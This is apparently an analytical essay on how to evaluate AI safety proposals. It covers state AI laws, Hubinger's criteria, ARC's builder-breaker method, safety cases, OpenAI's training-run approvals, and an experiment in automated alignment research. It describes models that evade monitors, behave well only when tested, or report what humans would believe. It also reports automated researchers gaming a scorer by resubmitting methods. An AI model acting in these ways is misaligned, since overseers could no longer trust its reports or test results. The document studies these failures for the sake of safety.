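People may lose interest in a problem once someone appears to have dealt with it. Campos feared that responsible scaling policies would mislead governments into thinking AI risk had been dealt with. He wanted companies to call the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments", state that nobody could show they were sufficient, and describe the laws that would be sufficient.

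Hubinger expected early successes to make stronger measures easier. He cites research suggesting that American presidents who succeed in Congress tend to gain further success and higher approval instead of using up their influence. Karnofsky's more practical reason is that legislators find it much easier to require what AI companies already do. He also warns that a very burdensome rule that achieves little can cause a backlash against safety in general.

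#### Three state laws

State laws provide a limited test of whether small measures prepare the way for larger ones. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill more demanding than SB 53, which he signed in September 2025. SB 53 relies mainly on transparency and requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and Illinois later added SB 315.

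Companies adopted voluntary policies, and states then began to require some of the same practices, which at first sight supports Hubinger's view. Anthropic says the principles behind the voluntary policies helped inform the laws in California and New York.

The order of events can't prove that one law caused the next. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's governor signed SB 53. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act only after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53, and some of those changes weakened it. SB 53 therefore seems to have influenced what New York's law contained more than whether New York had one.

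The laws may also have common causes. Legislators in all three states could see that AI was becoming more capable and that voters were worried, and they could borrow from the same voluntary policies, so each state might have acted even if the others hadn't. Looking only at states that passed laws also leaves out any state where a voluntary promise persuaded legislators that they didn't need a law.

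A better test would compare many similar states, some with a small law and some without, and count how many in each group later passed a stronger one. Three states are too few. It also matters whether the laws become stronger or merely spread. In February 2026, Karnofsky observed that the most promising laws largely required companies to have a policy like Anthropic's, and that none had come close to requiring a pause or specific, ambitious safeguards.

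Federal law could also end the sequence, as the original FRONTIER Act might have done by limiting what states could add.

### Telling a weak measure from a harmful one

A weak measure does little harm if nobody takes more risk because of it. It is therefore most useful to ask what companies and governments would do without it. A poor test of a model that a company would release anyway wastes some money and may still find a problem. But if the company would hold the model back without the test, someone should find out how many dangerous models the test misses before anyone relies on it.

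For a research project, it helps to ask whether a developer with no interest in safety would want the results, and how soon that developer would have found them anyway. For a restriction, the main questions are who remains free to continue, how much of the work they would take over, and how much more dangerous their work would be. Someone without even rough answers has little basis for claiming that the measure will or won't backfire.

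A law or public commitment can also do harm by making a stronger one harder to adopt. A reporting law that proves too weak does little harm if states are free to go further, but it could do much more if it prevented them from responding to what they learned from the reports.

Finally, can people reverse the measure, and would they notice in time that they should? A law can set a date by which legislators must review it, and a company can agree to tell the public before it weakens a safeguard. Anthropic's pledge was easy to reverse. That would have helped if pausing had turned out to be a mistake, but it also meant people couldn't rely on the pledge.

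## Methods for evaluating a proposal

People who judge proposals one at a time can easily forget to ask an important question, so researchers, funders and AI companies have developed set procedures for evaluating a proposal without comparing it to a complete plan. These include Soares's test of whether a proposal would solve the central problem if it succeeded, and numerical models of the total risk. Most of the others began as ways to choose research projects. AI companies now also have to decide whether to continue a particular training run, and OpenAI has started using safety cases for that.

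### Four criteria for eleven proposals

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) evaluates eleven machine learning proposals on the same four criteria: outer alignment, inner alignment, training competitiveness, and performance competitiveness. Most earlier work had looked at one proposal at a time or neglected inner alignment.

The first criterion, outer alignment, is whether people would like the result if a model pursued the goal that its training rewards. The second, inner alignment, is whether training will produce a model that pursues that goal rather than a different one. The third, training competitiveness, is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing that lead. The fourth, performance competitiveness, is whether the finished AI could do the work people want advanced AI to do.

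One of the eleven proposals is to train agents by trial and error in a setting that rewards honesty and cooperation, then inspect their internal workings. Hubinger doubts that anyone could predict which behaviour would emerge in such a complex setting. The agents might learn to cooperate with each other but not with people. Inspection would let developers discard a bad model and start again, but a deceptive model might evade detection. The training could also be expensive, and a setting that teaches every useful skill would be hard to design.

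The evaluation produces a list of strengths and open questions for each proposal, with no overall score. It helps evaluators avoid the common mistake of praising a method for its safety when nobody would use it. Hubinger points out that doing nothing is safe in the sense that it can't directly cause a catastrophe, but it leaves the existing risk unchanged.

Hubinger left out international agreements and every other approach that doesn't build advanced AI through machine learning, so his criteria can't be used to assess evaluators, a ban, or most of the measures that governments are considering. He also warns that he judged his own version of each proposal, which its supporters might not endorse.

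### Builder and breaker

The Alignment Research Center's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes a more adversarial method. A "builder" proposes a way to train an AI, and a "breaker" describes a specific case in which the proposal would fail. The case must be plausible given what people know, but it need not be likely. The builder changes the proposal, and the breaker tries again.

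ARC's main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. The builder suggests training a reporter, the part meant to reveal what the AI knows, on questions whose answers people can check. The breaker replies that the reporter might learn to predict what a person watching the camera would believe. In training, its answers would be identical to an honest reporter's. If a thief then put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the reporter would answer that the diamond was safe, even though the AI knew it was gone.

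The breaker can reject a proposal this way without running an experiment, which is useful when the AI in question doesn't exist yet. But a proposal that survives may still fail in cases its breakers didn't think of. The method also ignores costs. And if the breaker may choose any case, almost any partial measure fails. For example, a breaker could defeat every safeguard at one company by imagining a careless company abroad. So the builder has to state first what the proposal would achieve and under what conditions.

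Bowman's plan is similar, except that it uses real models. A team would build misaligned models to get past a company's checks.

### A questionnaire and a formula

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, includes a questionnaire for researchers. They describe which dangers their work would reduce, directly or indirectly, and a future scenario in which it could prevent a sudden, large loss of life. They then report possible weaknesses, such as strong theoretical assumptions, reliance on human supervision, or a loss of performance that competitors might refuse to accept.

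Another part of the questionnaire covers the balance between safety and general capabilities. Answering it might have helped researchers foresee that training with human feedback would also make models more capable. The questionnaire doesn't produce a score, and Hendrycks and Mazeika note that no single answer determines whether the work is relevant. Its main weakness is that researchers assess their own projects, and those who want to publish a paper can usually think of a scenario in which it would help prevent a catastrophe.

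Funders have a different problem, because they have to compare projects that have little in common. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, chose areas to support by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who also proposed truthful AI, turned these into three factors that can be multiplied together. Applied to catastrophic risk, they are:

- how much the risk would fall if people solved the whole problem
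- what share of the problem they would solve by increasing the resources by a given percentage
- what percentage increase an extra dollar represents

Suppose a complete solution would lower the risk by 10 percentage points, and doubling the money spent on the problem would solve 5 percent of it. If funders now spend $10 million a year, an extra $1 million is a 10 percent increase. It would solve about 0.5 percent of the problem and lower the risk by about 0.05 percentage points. If they spent $1 billion a year, the same $1 million would lower the risk by only about 0.0005 points.

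This calculation assumes that solving part of the problem brings part of the benefit. If half an alignment method is useless, the funder should estimate how much the money raises the chance of a complete solution. A field may also be neglected because capable people tried it and gave up. And because the formula compares problems, a funder can't use it to choose between two projects on the same problem, or to judge whether either might do harm. Todd still uses neglectedness, but reduces the risk of harm by ruling out contested measures first.

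### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that such arguments are already common in aviation and nuclear power. The developer makes a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. For instance, a company might claim that a model can't escape during training because its computers have no internet connection, attempts to break out have failed, and someone will stop the run if a monitor raises an alarm.

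*Safety Cases* (2024) groups the possible arguments into four kinds.

| Argument | What the developer claims | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model couldn't cause a catastrophe if it tried | Testers didn't bring out its full abilities |
| Control | Safeguards would stop the model if it tried | The model finds a route nobody tested |
| Trustworthiness | The model wouldn't try | It behaves well only when it expects a test |
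| Deference | Trustworthy AI advisers judge the model safe | The advisers are mistaken or misaligned |

The inability argument is the first of these to fail as models improve, as Anthropic found with biological weapons. A developer then has to rely on the other three, which are harder to support.

#### OpenAI's position

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. But OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

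Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI would approve a training run. After the training team writes its case for the run, someone from another team writes a dissent identifying flaws in the case and independently estimating the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a high-priority alert goes unanswered for too long, the run pauses automatically. A new discovery that might invalidate the case, such as a security vulnerability, triggers a plan for pausing all affected runs.

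The dissenter has much the same job as ARC's breaker, but examines a real system under a deadline. The dissenter also works for the company, so the arrangement depends on whether an employee can safely write a dissent that delays an important model.

The OpenAI guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI reported that it had since introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model enters each new stage, from research to use by employees to public release.

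Outsiders will check some of the claims. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months. The team will assess whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The last question matters most because finding no misbehaviour is much weaker evidence that there was none if OpenAI can't detect that reasoning.

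On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a similar rule for the whole industry. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they build more powerful systems, and the first threshold would be the ability to reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

#### When the science is incomplete

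A safety case for a frontier model has to use theories that researchers still dispute, whereas one for an aircraft can draw on well-tested physics and many years of accident records. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes even the debate about how to write safety cases for frontier models as "nascent".

The chance that a safety case's argument is wrong may matter much more than the stated risk. Suppose a company concludes that a model carries a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe, but there is a 5 percent chance that a central assumption in its safety case is false, in which case the risk is 20 percent. The total risk is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 20, or about 1.1 percent, which is 11 times the stated figure. Safeguards that reduced the 0.1 percent to zero would lower the total only to 1 percent, while research that halved the chance of a false assumption would lower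 it to about 0.6 percent.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains how, when AI systems do much of the alignment research, developers could wrongly believe they have found a solution. If developers fail and know it, they could still stop. But the research and the resulting safety assessment might look compelling while containing errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, and developers would then go ahead. This can happen even if no AI is trying to mislead them.

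When a science is incomplete, narrow claims are easier to support than broad ones. Engineers understand network security much better than they understand a model's goals, so a company can make a fairly good argument that a model can't reach the internet during a particular run. OpenAI therefore relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and doesn't give frontier models live internet access then. But the containment argument doesn't apply after public release, when users want the model to have internet access.

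People can also use a safety case to see which assumptions to check and when to withdraw approval. If the case depends on monitors being able to read a model's reasoning, the company should reconsider the case when that reasoning becomes harder to read.

Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considers OpenAI's guidelines a good list, and thinks following them would put the company far ahead of current practice. But he doesn't think following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries that a process of listing risks and then dealing with each one may miss the risk that matters. Amodei found the same problem with Anthropic's list of requirements. Mowshowitz would also count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it. That seems right, because a blocked attempt supports the claim that the safeguards work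 but undermines any claim that the model is trustworthy.

### An appraisal of automated alignment research

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported an experiment in using AI to fix alignment failures. They did the work through an Anthropic programme for outside researchers. A revised version has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which better describes what they found.

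They chose ten failures that other researchers had already learned to measure.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request disguised by a trick |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully for an advantage it doesn't need |
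| Deception | States something it "knows" is false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

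For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result, and all five copies could see the scores and build on each other's work. The copies weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions.

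The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. A method that raised a model's result from 40 percent to 70 scored one half, because it closed half the gap to 100. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so a method couldn't score well by improving on only one test. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

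The methods improved the scores on all ten failures. For each failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also helped for almost every failure in longer conversations where the auditing tool Petri tried to provoke bad behaviour.

#### The comparison with human researchers

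Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people for seven of the ten failures. The participants averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, according to Anthropic, the automated researchers closed 85 percent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 percent.

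But the people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the automated researchers tried about 150 methods per failure and learned from the scores, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates how good the winner is. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores typically varied by 2 points through chance, the top scorer would appear about 5 points better than it was.

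The experiment gives better evidence that automated search is cheap. Five automated researchers working for 48 hours cost $960 at the reported rate of $4 an hour each, plus the cost of the processors, while eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200. In another test, giving the automated researchers a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

Chen and colleagues also tested the method in a way closer to how a company might use it. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on the alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. It had already had some alignment training before Sonnet 5 began.

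The paper lists several other limits. Benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use. Nobody tested whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. The methods may have harmed abilities that the three capability tests didn't cover. Researchers at leading companies might also have had better ideas than the 28 participants.

A monitor also caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods reported as best was among these attempts. But Claude Opus 4.8 did both the research and the final review for cheating, so it may have missed the kinds of cheating that it tends to excuse.

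#### The four criteria applied

The method does well on Hubinger's criteria for competitiveness but less well on those for alignment. It takes few enough resources that a company could use it without losing its lead, and the trained models keep most of their measured abilities.

Outer alignment is the main weakness. A model that scored perfectly on the benchmarks for all ten failures could still do something terrible that isn't on the list, so people wouldn't want a powerful AI to pursue those scores as its goal. On inner alignment, the unseen benchmark and the audits are good evidence that these small models changed their behaviour and didn't just memorise a test, but they are weaker evidence for a model capable enough to recognise an audit.

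These criteria are a little unfair to the experiment, since Chen and colleagues never claimed to have a complete way of building safe AI. They can use the builder-breaker method to defend a narrower claim.

#### The breaker's turn

The builder might claim that the method will reduce any measurable failure. The breaker could then imagine a model that learns to behave well whenever it detects a test. This model would score better on every benchmark, including the unseen one, without behaving any better in real use.

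The builder could answer that Chen and colleagues, when working on larger models, rejected methods that made the models more aware of being tested. The breaker would then suppose that the model notices the test but gives no sign of it. To answer that, the builder would need a way to measure awareness that doesn't depend on what the model reveals.

The breaker might also choose a failure that appears only after an AI has worked on a task for several days. The automated researchers can try hundreds of ideas because each training run takes half an hour. If they had to wait a week to see each failure, 150 attempts in sequence would take almost three years. Because of such delays, Chen and colleagues expect alignment research to speed up less than capability research, where feedback is easier to get.

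The original claim fails, but a narrower one holds up fairly well: automated researchers can find useful training methods at low cost for failures that good benchmarks measure quickly.

#### Known and unknown failures

Success against known failures would be good evidence about unknown ones if both had the same causes. A training method that reduced deception might also reduce related behaviour that nobody has thought to test for.

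The experiment doesn't establish that methods generalise from one failure to another, because the unseen benchmark for each failure was another test of the same failure. Researchers could test this by optimising a model on nine of the failures and then measuring the tenth. The code and benchmarks are public, so others could try it. There is already some reason for caution, since methods optimised on a single benchmark didn't generalise well even to other tests of the same failure.

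Fixing one failure can make another worse. When Sonnet 5 worked on all ten failures together, Chen and colleagues rejected any solution that significantly worsened one of them. They couldn't check whether a solution worsened failures they didn't know about.

The method can still help with an unknown failure once someone discovers it. Suppose researchers normally take six months to discover a new failure and build benchmarks for it, then three months to find a good fix. Automated researchers that found the fix in two days would cut the total from nine months to about six. Speeding up the automated work further would save at most two more days, so it would make sense to move people to discovery.

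Chen and colleagues suggest ways to automate some of that work too. An AI could study earlier generations of models to predict how the next one might fail, or turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. The first idea is limited because the AI would learn only from failures that people noticed.

### Worst-case and average-case standards

The breaker defeated the broad claim with cases that might be rare. Those cases are enough to reject the claim under a worst-case standard, which requires a proposal to work in every plausible case. People using an average-case standard instead weight each case by how likely it is, as Carlsmith does with the different versions of the alignment problem.

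Suppose a company can use one of two training methods. The first leaves a 2 percent risk of catastrophe if the model isn't scheming and a 60 percent risk if it is. The second leaves risks of 8 and 10 percent in those two cases.

| Chance that the model is scheming | Average risk, first method | Average risk, second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6% | 8.0% |
| 10% | 7.8% | 8.2% |
| 20% | 13.6% | 8.4% |

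A worst-case standard always favours the second method, even though that method has about three times the average risk of the first if scheming is very unlikely. An average-case standard favours the first method when the chance of scheming is below about 11 percent. But nobody can currently distinguish a 10 percent chance from a 12 percent one, so the average offers little guidance near that threshold.

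Researchers have good reasons to use a worst-case standard in early work. They don't yet know what future AI will be like, so they can't say how often a method would fail. A counterexample may take an afternoon to find and can show them what to fix. A method that survived every plausible case would be useful however AI turned out, and failing the test at this stage does no damage. Shimi's defence of productive mistakes is a reason to keep working on a flawed idea, but not a reason to stop looking for its flaws.

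Deployment decisions are different because the company has a particular model, some evidence about how it behaves, and alternatives that carry their own risks. If the company rejected every safeguard that could conceivably fail, it would have none. It could refuse to deploy anything, but the risk from other developers would remain. An average-case standard lets the company compare these options.

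The average outcome is a poor guide when a mistake is permanent and its probability is mostly a guess. A company that offers a model through its own servers can withdraw it after an unexpected failure, so it can reasonably accept some unlikely problems. It can't take back the model's weights once they are published, so before publishing them it has much more reason to consider what the worst plausible user, or the model itself, could do.
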